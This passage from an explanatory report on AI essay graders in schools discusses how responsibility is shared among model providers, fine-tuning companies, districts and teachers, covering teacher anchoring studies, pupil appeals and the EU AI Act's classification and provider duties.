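In 2022, the philosopher Trystan Goetze proposed a middle position, which Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss. Goetze compares developers' ties to their software with parents' ties to their children, or citizens' ties to their country. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may feel ashamed and offer to pay for it without having done anything wrong. Goetze calls this kind of tie "moral entanglement" and the responsibility that comes with it "vicarious". On this view, the company in the pupil's case could owe an explanation and help in correcting the score, even if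 it deserves no blame.

Moral entanglement could also become an easy way to express regret without accepting responsibility. In 2023 a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company felt awful about it. Grodzinsky and colleagues interpret this as feeling awful without feeling responsible, because he attributed the bug to the library. In their view, developers of learning systems can claim merely vicarious responsibility only if they have tried carefully to anticipate problems and reduce the risks. Otherwise, they are more directly responsible.

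Lack of control can excuse a party from blame but still leave it accountable. A company that took every reasonable precaution should be able to show what it did.

### Do duties that everyone holds get done?

Another worry is that if everyone is responsible, each party will leave the work to the others. The translation engineer did this when he assumed the next engineer would deal with bias. *LAAF*, which reviews 122 studies of applications built on language models, reports that organisations routinely deploy them without naming anyone accountable or defining how people can have mistakes corrected.

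Extra parties can make a fault more likely to be missed if each checks less carefully because of the others. Suppose a company that knows it is the only safeguard has an 80% chance of finding the grader's dialect gap, and so a 20% chance of missing it. If the provider, the company and the district all checked independently and just as carefully, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if each relaxed because of the others and had only a 30% chance of finding the gap, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.7³, or about 34%, which is worse than one careful company. Three independent checks are better than one careful check only if each has more than about a 42% chance of finding the gap. That threshold would be higher if all three used the same test essays, because they would tend to miss the same faults.

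The obvious remedy is to give each party its own duties instead of a shared one, for example by dividing up the testing as Hacker and Holweg propose. If a test didn't happen, it would be clear who had failed to run it. Widder and Nafus suggest something similar for model cards, documents that describe a model and its limitations. Each party could add what it had learned before passing the card on, and a manager could specify who writes which part.

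But if each party has a duty to check only its own component, nobody may look for faults that arise when the components are combined. Such faults accounted for most of the dialect gap in the earlier example. The fine-tuning company should have the duty to look for them, since it chose both the model and the essays and can test them together.

The company may not have enough essays in each dialect to do this well. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme that could help in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. They add a middle layer, the "subfloor", between the foundation model and the specific application (the "surface"). The subfloor would serve one field, such as medicine, and organisations such as non-profits, local governments or unions would own it. In one of their hypothetical cases, patient groups pool recordings of different dialects and accents to improve and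 audit a shared speech-recognition model, because a single clinic would have too few.

Schools could do the same with essays. A group of districts, teachers and parents could collect writing in many dialects, have several teachers score it, and use it to test any grader that a company wanted to sell. A provider would find it harder to ignore two hundred districts than one. The parents would also be deciding about something concrete. Suresh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a teacher, who could be asked whether a model should value "being respectful" over "conveying clear intentions", or could instead be asked about the risks of a tutoring tool in their own classroom.

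Suresh and colleagues concede that a layered framework diffuses accountability for harm, in ways scholars have not yet worked out. They compare a model provider to Apple, which sets rules for its App Store and removes apps that break them. They write that it is still unclear when a foundation model becomes responsible for harms in the layers above it, or what responsibility a subfloor has for faults it inherits and passes on. If the districts' group approved a grader that later marked students down for using a dialect, the provider and the company could blame the group too.

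The group would therefore need a duty of its own, such as publishing its tests, and the company shouldn't be able to answer a complaint by citing the group's approval. Even then, it might not work, because volunteers have limited time, and Suresh and colleagues warn that powerful firms can use public participation for show. *LAAF* found that researchers mostly argue for accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects, so it is hard to know whether such a group would catch more faults or only give the pupil one more place to complain.

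## How much can be asked of the school and the teacher?

A pupil who doubts a score will usually complain to a teacher, not to a software company. The district bought the grader and the teacher confirmed the score, so people will expect one of them to have prevented any mistake. Whether that is fair depends on what they knew and how well a teacher can check a score that software has already suggested.

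### What only the school knows

The district decides how much depends on the grader's scores. It may buy the grader for practice exercises and two years later use it to choose pupils for the advanced course. The companies might notice only an increase in essays in May, so the district is responsible for the new use and should tell the fine-tuning company about it. It also decides whether a score goes straight onto a pupil's record or stays provisional, and how a pupil can appeal.

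Schools also know their pupils. Education Week (2025) describes a teacher who reads an AI tool's comments before passing them on, and adapts them to "the kid that I know". Some evidence from medicine suggests that such knowledge is valuable. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that contextual information the AI lacked improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions did not improve it on average.

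Knowing the pupil can also make marking less fair, because a teacher may score the pupil's reputation instead of the essay. Someone who doesn't know the pupil should probably score the essay, and a teacher who does can help decide whether the pupil should lose a place over one bad essay.

The district also has to find out whether the grader works on its own pupils' essays. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so good results elsewhere are weak evidence. Suppose teachers score 200 local essays without seeing the grader's scores, and the differences between their scores and the grader's have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The district would then know the grader's average error to within about 0.11 points. That is enough to detect a grader that is half a point too harsh, but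 not a small difference in how it treats different dialects. At five minutes an essay, the check takes about 17 hours, which is reasonable to ask of a district but not of one teacher.

### Does a teacher's check catch the mistakes?

The economist Rigissa Megalokonomou remarks in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that the usual reassurance about AI is that a human will check its work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one and deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the score and the other half that an AI system had.

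When the suggested score was too low, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the fair score if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if they thought it came from AI. Using a regression, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, although the plain averages differ by only 0.20. When the suggested score was too high, the supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

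The error that remained under both labels seems more worrying than the difference between the labels. The suggested score was three points too low, and after review the average teacher was still about 1.5 points from the fair score. Some of this error may have nothing to do with the suggestion, since no teacher in the experiment marked the work without one. A planned trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (AEA RCT Registry), would provide that comparison by having 1,000 of its 3,000 teachers mark a script without AI.

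It is hard to know whether teachers would do better or worse with essays. The Greek teachers could work out the fair score by counting, which nobody can do with an essay, but they were answering a survey, with no real pupil to worry about. They rated the AI less favourably than the colleague and still left more of its harshness uncorrected, so general distrust of AI did not protect the pupil. They deferred most if they were young, highly educated and confident with technology, so a district can't solve the problem by giving the job to its keenest users of AI.

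Psychologists call this pull towards a suggested number anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, defines it as a systematic shift from a person's unaided estimate towards the AI's prediction. It measures reliance on the AI as

R = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

where "own" is the person's estimate before seeing the AI's. If a teacher would have given an essay a 5, sees a 3 and settles on a 4, R is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A teacher who ignores the grader has an R of 0, and one who adopts its score has an R of 1.

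People do not always defer to AI. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people also responded too little to AI predictions, but made less effort when the AI was confident. An AI grader's confident mistakes may therefore get the least careful review.

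A district that requires teachers to review every score still needs to know how many mistakes they catch. It could tell teachers that it will mix in some old essays with deliberately wrong scores, then count how many they correct. It could also have teachers score each essay before they see the AI's score, so that the AI's score can't anchor their judgment. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) recommends using AI as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies for review. However, teachers who score first have to read every essay, which removes most of the time saved.

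Human review may work better for feedback than for scores. In a randomised trial with 354 undergraduates and 1,366 essays, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) found that AI-mediated feedback led to better revisions, with an effect size of 0.5, usually considered medium. A poor comment also does less damage than a wrong score, since the student can ignore it.

### What people think their own job is

Checking scores is only one of the duties that come with an automated grader. *Doing Responsibilities with Automated Grading Systems* (2024) used a focus group and interviews to study how teachers, students, exam administrators and developers in higher education understood and handled their responsibilities. It treats responsibility as something people continually work out in practice, before, during and after a system's design. The lead author's doctoral thesis, summarised in Stockholm University's *Thesis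 defence* (2025), likewise concludes that responsibility is "made and remade among actors" over a system's life.

Including exam administrators was a good choice, because discussions of AI grading often cover only the developer and the teacher. In many schools an administrator sets the deadlines, records the scores and receives the appeals. If responsibilities keep moving, some can also end up with nobody. For example, the person who tested the AI grader before the purchase may have left by the time the company updates it, and nobody may have taken over the testing.

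The 2024 study also describes responsibility as shared with nonhuman things, such as software and data. This is a useful reminder that design affects what people do. For example, a button that confirms thirty scores at once makes a teacher less likely to read all thirty essays. But an AI grader can't explain itself to a school board or suffer consequences, so it can't take over any of a person's accountability.

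Students seem to expect more from teachers than a correct score. In a pilot with 19 teachers, *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) found that teachers kept the final decision on grades and that students wanted them involved. "They want me to see their jokes and emotions," one teacher said. In *'They want You to Read Their Work'* (Doyle, Nash and colleagues, 2025), 12 teachers tried an AI feedback tool and students took part in focus groups. The title expresses the same wish. These studies are small, but they suggest that teachers have a duty to read students' work themselves, which even a perfectly accurate AI grader could not fulfil.

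*Situated AI ethics*, a comparison of seven countries by Raffaghelli, Vartiainen and colleagues, found that schools and governments often make teachers the "moral gatekeepers" of AI without adequate support.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

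One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water. Early news coverage blamed the operators. It later came out that the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters, one of which had clogged and started the accident.

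Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Within days, though, attention turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault.

A teacher can end up in a similar position. Education Week mentions that secondary teachers may have more than 150 students. An essay of 500 tokens has about 375 words and takes about 90 seconds to read, so reading 150 of them takes three hours and 45 minutes, not counting time to think about the scores. If the district allows two hours for confirming scores, the teacher has 48 seconds per essay. The district has then made proper review impossible, and blaming the teacher who clicked "confirm" would be unfair. Elish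 describes a 2015 Tesla proposal with the same weakness, in which a driver would "sign off" on the car's lane changes by using the turn signal.

Elish's idea does not fit every accident. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries had established the cause. A district that investigates before naming anyone would make scapegoating less likely.

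A small dialect gap resembles the Therac-25 fault, because no teacher could see it in one class. But a teacher who has time to look at a full-page essay scored 0 and confirms the score anyway is at fault, whatever caused it. Elish describes how people assign blame and doesn't argue that operators are always innocent. She accepts that the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall.

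The teacher's share of responsibility is larger still if the district has approved one grader and banned other tools, but the teacher pastes thirty essays into a general chatbot. The teacher has chosen the model and written the prompt, and the district's tests of the approved grader don't show how well the chatbot grades. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier material in a conversation can bias later grades, and recommends that teachers grade each submission in a separate session. If the teacher puts all thirty essays into one conversation, the last pupil's score may depend partly on the other 29.

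This teacher knew the rule and could have followed it, so the crumple zone is no defence. But the district may share the blame if it never explained the rule, or knew that many teachers were breaking it and did nothing. Workload also affects how much can be asked of a teacher. Swanson (2026), a teacher, recalls in *I Built an AI Grading Tool* returning from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. Swanson built a grading tool in response, and later removed the feature that returned AI grades to students without review. However the blame is divided, the district owes the pupil an explanation and a corrected score, because it employs the teacher and issues the grade.

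### An appeal that a pupil could use

An appeal has to start with notice, since pupils can't challenge software they don't know about. With each score, the district could tell pupils that software suggested it, what it will affect, and how long they have to object. The score should stay provisional until that time runs out. Swanson found that students challenged the AI sooner than they challenged him. Notice may therefore bring more complaints, but some will reveal mistakes that the teachers missed.

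The pupil also needs reasons. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) proposes that each score should be traceable to explicit criteria in the rubric and that the instructor should remain responsible for the grade. A comment from the software may not be enough. In the pilot with 19 teachers, one reported that students were confused when the feedback was very positive but the score was low. Since the grader's training examples included no reasons, an explanation it produces afterwards may not describe what led to the score. For an appeal, a teacher should write a few sentences about the essay itself.

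The person who re-marks the essay should not see the earlier score, which could anchor their judgment, or the pupil's name. If the new score differs from the old one, a third reader could settle it. The district should also say in advance whether a re-mark can lower a score, since that risk might put off pupils with good cases.

Some essays are worth rereading even if nobody complains. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared AI and human totals on a 20-mark handwritten university exam. The correlation was 0.97, but the AI gave 0.68 marks too many on average, and individual differences could be large enough to change a student's grade. The study recommends that AI assist the instructor but not replace them near grade boundaries. Rereading the 2,525 essays just below the pass mark in the earlier example would take about 210 hours at five minutes each, or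 roughly three hours per teacher if each has 150 pupils. That seems reasonable for an exam that decides who gets a place.

When an AI grader gives a pupil the wrong score, correcting that score does not fix the fault in the grader. No More Marking's *The ethics of AI assessment* argues that exam systems' established processes for handling human errors do not work with AI. The firm has an interest in saying this because it sells assessment services, but there is a good reason to agree. A tired examiner's slip may affect one essay, while a fault in an AI grader is likely to affect every similar essay.

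*Dolphin* (2019) describes an older system that graded the spoken language of elementary school pupils in China and had a simple way to look for such faults. Its developers asked teachers and parents to check one result at random in every five assignments of one type, and let them report wrong grades through the app. Three low ratings in a row for the same child triggered an alert, and the teacher then had to check all of that child's recent ratings. Because the alert required three ratings, it could not help a pupil who takes one exam a year. The developers also advised using such tools only for practice, not for entrance exams.

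For a yearly exam, the district needs to collect its appeals in one place. In the earlier example, 75 of 1,000 dialect speakers and 75 of 9,000 other pupils wrongly failed. If one in five of them appeals and wins, the 30 successful appeals will be spread across about 67 teachers, most of whom will see one or none. The district can see that dialect speakers win appeals at nine times the rate of other pupils, but only if it records who speaks a dialect, which needs care with privacy. It should also check a random sample, because families who distrust the school may not appeal.

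The district can then send the company the disputed essays, the human scores and the version of the grader that produced the original scores. The company can test whether the fault was already in the base model and, if it was, report it to the provider. If the company finds a fault, it should also tell every district that uses the grader, so that they can rescore the essays of pupils who never appealed.

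## Which duties does the EU AI Act give to each company and to the school?

If the school district is in the European Union, the AI Act will make some of the good practices described so far legally required. From 2 December 2027, the company that sells the grader will have to test it and manage its risks, and the district will have to assign competent people to oversee it. A pupil who loses a place because of a score will be able to ask the district for an explanation. The model provider already has duties, but they concern the model in general and have little to do with classrooms.

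### Separate rules for models and systems

The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. Hacker and Holweg explain that a model becomes a system only when it is combined with further components, such as a user interface. In the running case, the 70 billion parameters are the model. The grader is a system because it also has a screen for teachers, a rubric and a rule for turning the model's output into a score.

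The rules for models depend mainly on how powerful the model is. According to the European Commission, which enforces them, a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning its effects could be serious enough to reach much of the EU market or society. Providers of those models must also evaluate them for such risks and report serious incidents. Training the fictional base model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so it is a general-purpose model but is not presumed to pose systemic risk.

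The rules for a system depend on its purpose, not on the size of the model inside it. The strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The others have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including policing, employment and education.

### When a grader is high-risk

Annex III lists four uses of AI in education: deciding who is admitted to an institution or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits a person, and detecting cheating in tests. An essay grader falls under the second. If the company markets it to choose pupils for advanced courses, it probably also falls under the first and third.

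The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps pupils improve. A grader is high-risk if its scores count towards a final grade, even as one of several marks during the year. A tool that only comments on practice essays is not high-risk, but a learning assistant that gives pupils feedback all term is if teachers also use its reports to decide grades.

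The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the company sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The company has to classify the grader before selling it, so it can't wait to see how schools use it.

The system is still high-risk if a teacher confirms every score. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems rather than exempting systems that have it. This seems right, given how much of the error in a wrong suggestion the Greek teachers left uncorrected.

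There is a way out in Article 6(3), which exempts a system on the list if it does one of four limited jobs. The Commission wants these exceptions read narrowly, and an ordinary essay grader fits none of them:

- The first is a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by year group. The Commission says that giving something a score goes beyond this.
- The second is improving work a person has already finished, but the teacher has not yet marked the essay.
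- The third is detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions. A tool that notices when a teacher suddenly marks more harshly than before would qualify.
- The fourth is preparing for an assessment. A tool that evaluates the individual case is doing more than preparing.

The third exception applies to the last section's idea of using AI as a "second grader" after the teacher. Under this exception, the Commission would allow a tool to compare a finished mark with past marking and flag a discrepancy for proper human review, but not to infer criteria from past marking and propose a new assessment. A second grader that scores each essay itself is therefore probably still high-risk, even though it leaves the teacher freer to judge than AI that grades before the teacher does.

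A system also loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means it automatically processes their data to evaluate personal aspects of them. The Commission expects education systems will often do this. The company decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but an authority can later disagree and order corrections.

### Six ways to become a provider

A provider has many more duties than a deployer, so firms usually prefer to be deployers. Hacker and Holweg identify six ways an organisation using someone else's AI can become a provider, sometimes without knowing it. Four come from the text of the Act, and the other two are their own interpretation.

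| How an organisation becomes a provider | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It builds a general-purpose model into a system | Article 3(68) | The fine-tuning company makes the grader |
| It puts its name on a high-risk system | Article 25(1)(a) | The district renames the grader after itself |
| It puts its name on a general-purpose model | Authors' analogy with Article 25(1)(a) | The company presents the base model as its own |
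| It changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk | Article 25(1)(c) | The district uses a practice tool to mark an exam |
| It substantially modifies a high-risk system | Article 25(1)(b) | Another firm retrains the finished grader for a different exam |
| It substantially modifies a general-purpose model | Authors' analogy with Article 25(1), supported by Recital 109 | The company, if its fine-tuning counts as substantial |

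The fine-tuning company takes the first route by building a system around the model and selling it. Because grading is on the high-risk list, the company has all the duties of a high-risk provider. These duties don't depend on the fine-tuning, so a rival that wrote a long prompt for the unmodified model and sold the result as an exam grader would have them too.

The fifth route does not apply here, although fine-tuning sounds like a substantial modification. Article 25(1)(b) covers changes to a high-risk system that is already on the market, and the base model is neither high-risk nor a system.

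The fourth route is the one a school is most likely to take by accident. The district in the last section bought a grader for practice exercises and two years later used it to choose pupils for the advanced course. If the company had sold the grader only for practice, the district would have changed the grader's purpose and would now be the provider of a high-risk system. It would need technical documentation and a risk management process for software whose inner workings it cannot examine.

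In such cases, the first provider stops being the provider of that particular system, according to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. This departs from nested accountability. The first provider must normally still help the new one, with an exception discussed below.

### The one-third test

The sixth route is the most disputed. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Act does not settle who must comply when someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model. The rules in Article 25(1) on who becomes a provider cover only changes to systems. Under Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider's duties after fine-tuning should be limited to the modification, but the recital does not specify who has those duties.

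Hacker and Holweg think it must mean the firm that did the fine-tuning, since the original provider often won't know about it. Otherwise, they argue, someone could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to manage the added risk. They accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Commission adopted a similar reading in its July 2025 guidelines, but set a high threshold. A firm that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the change is significant. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

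We can apply this to the grader with the rule of thumb used earlier:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The threshold is a third of the original training's 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 2.1 × 10^24. The company's one pass through the 50 million tokens of scored essays took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 2.1 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/100,000 of the threshold.

Because the number of parameters is the same in both rounds of training, the test only has to compare the number of tokens. To cross the threshold, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or 10 billion essays. Some further training does use this much computing. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that all the training after the first stage may have made up 40% of the total for OpenAI's o1. But OpenAI is a leading developer and was working on its own model, and few firms that sell software to schools could afford anything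 similar.

A firm that did cross the threshold would have to document only what it had changed, including the new training data. The grading company would have this extra paperwork only if it crossed the threshold, but it remains the provider of a high-risk system either way.

### Who has to do what

The table gives the main duties, leaving out those that apply only to models with systemic risk.

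| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties or rights |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for the authorities; inform firms that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Fine-tuning company | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks; check the training and test data; test accuracy and robustness; write documentation and instructions; make human oversight possible; register the grader; monitor it after sale |
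| School district | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the grader; watch for problems and report them; keep logs; tell pupils about the grader; assess its effects on their rights |
| Pupil | Affected person | Can ask the district to explain a decision |

Before selling the grader, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For education systems, the company does this itself, without an outside inspector. The Act sets no minimum κ or maximum gap between dialects, so the company has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate and be ready to defend that choice.

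Technical standards are supposed to make this more precise, and a company that follows an official standard will be presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on how a provider should manage quality, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

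The district's duties are lighter, but they closely match the problems described in the last section. Article 26 requires the district to assign oversight of the grader to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A district that allows teachers 48 seconds per essay would struggle to show that it had given them enough support. A teacher working for the school has no separate role under the Act, so the employer remains responsible for making oversight possible.

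Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies providing public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The district must describe how it will use the grader, which groups the grader may affect, how it could harm them, and how people can complain. To do this properly, the district would have to multiply the company's error rate by the number of pupils near its own pass mark, as we did to find the 150 wrongful failures. The company therefore has to tell the district the error rate, preferably for each group of pupils.

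Article 86 gives the pupil a right to an explanation from the district. It covers decisions that rely on a high-risk system and have a legal or similarly significant effect, if the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A lost place in an advanced course might well qualify, but a low score on a practice essay would not. The district must explain what part the grader played and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require the district to correct the score or either company to give the pupil an explanation.

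### What the model provider has to share

The company cannot do all of this alone, because some of the grader's faults may come from the base model. The Commission says model providers must give downstream firms information about a model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, so that those firms can understand its capabilities and limitations. The company could use this information to learn what kinds of text the model was trained on, but it may not be able to learn whether the model scores equally good essays differently when they are in different dialects.

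Article 25 contains two stronger duties, but it isn't clear how they fit together. When someone else becomes the provider under Article 25(1), Article 25(2) requires the first provider to cooperate with them. Under amendments made in 2026, this includes sharing technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing where relevant. This is close to what a company needs for comparative testing. However, the duty doesn't apply if the first provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

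The other duty, in Article 25(4), has no opt-out. Anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider what information, access and help the supplier will give.

Which duty applies may depend on what the company bought. If it took a bare model and built a grader around it, Article 25(4) is the most natural fit, and the supplier can't use its terms to opt out. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) considers a firm that builds a recruiting tool on a general chat system accessed through an API. The paper treats this as a change of purpose under Article 25(1)(c), which triggers Article 25(2) and its opt-out. It finds it unclear whether a provider that has used the opt-out still has duties under Article 25(4).

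The better reading is that the written agreement is still necessary despite the opt-out, since the supplier can refuse to supply a company whose purpose it doesn't accept. It would be odd if the opt-out removed this requirement, because a model provider that knew its system underrated dialect could then keep quiet as long as its terms forbade high-risk use, even while it earned money from a company that sold exam graders.

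Providers of models that anyone can download may be exempt from the documentation duties if the licence is truly free and open and the model poses no systemic risk. Article 25(4) also exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. Read literally, the article requires a provider that publishes such a model to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, even though the provider may not know who those companies are. Perhaps a licence with enough technical information could serve as the agreement, but the article doesn't say so.

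Schnurr also notes that the Act does not appear to require a firm that modifies a system to notify the original provider. He doubts that a provider with many API customers could monitor all their uses. A provider could therefore comply with the Act without ever learning that its model was grading exams.

### A teacher with a general chatbot

In the last section, a teacher pasted thirty essays into a general chatbot. If the marks count towards a grade, this can have surprisingly large legal consequences. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that runs a few job applicants through ChatGPT for initial screening. In their view, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if someone checks the results by hand. By the same reasoning, the school would become a provider when a teacher used a chatbot to mark an exam. (If the teacher did so against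 the school's rules, it is harder to say which of them would have the role.)

But this applies only if the chatbot was not already high-risk. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that a system's intended purpose can include high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude them. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough to exclude it if the advertising promotes that use. If a chatbot company's advertisement showed a teacher using the chatbot to mark exams, the company would be the provider of a high-risk system and the school only a deployer.

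This gives chatbot companies a strong reason to clearly exclude exam grading in everything they publish. A school that allows it anyway is in a worse position than anyone else in this report. It has all the duties of a provider but, because the chatbot company excluded this use, no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them. No school could realistically carry out a conformity assessment of a general chatbot, so the rule is almost a ban on using one to give marks that count.

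It makes sense to give the heavier duties to the company that sells a dedicated grader, because it has chosen this business, can spread the cost of testing over many districts, and has data to test with. The threat of becoming a provider may be useful mainly because it pushes schools towards tested products.

The duties are less clear when the chatbot only helps with marking. Schnurr imagines university staff who use one to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand against those solutions. A mistake in a sample solution could lower every student's mark, even though the chatbot never processes the students' answers. If this use counts as changing the chatbot's purpose, a great many universities and employers will become providers, which he thinks would be out of proportion to the risk.

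### Changes after the sale

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system needs a new assessment. If someone other than the provider made the change, that party becomes the provider.

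For a grader, this could happen often. Schnurr discusses a hiring system whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. Its users also retrain it on recent data or adjust its scoring through a settings page. An essay grader could go through all three changes. A newer model can give the same essays different scores, as we have seen, so replacing the model could affect accuracy. Whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends partly on what the company wrote in its first assessment.

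The company can therefore assess either one model with one set of cut-points, or a range of cut-points and a planned procedure for replacing the model. Under the first kind of assessment, almost any change will require a new assessment, and a district that adjusts the cut-points might become a provider. The second kind takes the company more work at the start but lets it make changes within that range later. Districts should prefer the second kind, as long as the company has tested the whole range.

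Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. His paper appeared with CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from a lenient rule. But he also suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. If four updates each widened the grader's dialect gap by 0.05 points, none would look serious alone, but together they would widen it by 0.20 points. Comparing the latest version with the one originally assessed would reveal this, while comparing each version with the one before might not.

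### Dates and unfinished guidance

Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The rules for high-risk education systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Until then, the company and the district do not have the high-risk duties listed above. The pupil's right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so in practice it presumably won't apply before that date either.

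Some graders may have longer to comply. The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission's draft guidelines still gave that date as 2 August 2026. Under the guidelines, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that sold a grader to state schools before the cut-off and never changed it might therefore have until 2030. This is more plausible for a grader built on a downloaded model than for one that runs on a provider's servers, because the provider may retire the model long before then.

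The Commission has promised guidance on most of the open questions. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) that it published the draft on classification on 19 May 2026, after missing a deadline in February. A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, and a template for the district's impact assessment. The Commission was still preparing the value chain guidelines in May 2026, and Schnurr was making suggestions for both sets in June. Even final guidelines would not bind the Court of Justice.

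### Should more companies count as model providers?

The one-third test is easy to apply because a firm needs only a few figures and simple arithmetic. But it measures how much training the firm did, not how the training changed the model. Even a handful of examples can undo a model's safeguards, as the section on tracing faults showed.

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding a "consequence scan", in which a firm would assess how its modified model could fail and how serious the results might be. If the scan showed major risks, the firm would count as a model provider however little compute it had used. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass. Fine-tuning on data that under-represents some groups might not, if the model then helped to decide who could rent a home. Unlike the compute threshold, the scan also covers changes that involve no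 training, such as connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files.

For the essay grader, the scan would probably find a major risk, since pupils could lose their places because of examiners' prejudices. But the company would have few new duties, because as the provider of a high-risk system it already has to manage that risk and document its data.

The scan would matter more for a product outside the high-risk list. Suppose the same company sells a writing coach that comments on practice essays but never scores them. Under the draft guidelines the coach is not high-risk, and its fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold, so the Act gives the company hardly any duties beyond basic transparency. Yet the coach could tell thousands of pupils that their dialect is "not proper English", or give some groups more praise and less useful advice.

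Hacker and Holweg's proposal would bring this company under the rules for model providers, so it would have to document its changes and its new data. It would not have to test the coach with pupils who speak different dialects, though pupils need that testing. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list if certain conditions are met, and adding feedback tools that schools require pupils to use would address the problem more directly. This would also put heavy duties on many small and mostly harmless products, so the Commission would need better evidence of how much damage such feedback does.

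The scan also has a practical weakness, because the firm would carry it out itself and would have a reason not to find a major risk. Hacker and Holweg themselves expect firms to arrange their affairs to avoid becoming providers, and think they should. An authority could check the scan later, but whether a risk is "major" is more open to honest disagreement than whether 2.1 × 10^19 is more than 2.1 × 10^24.

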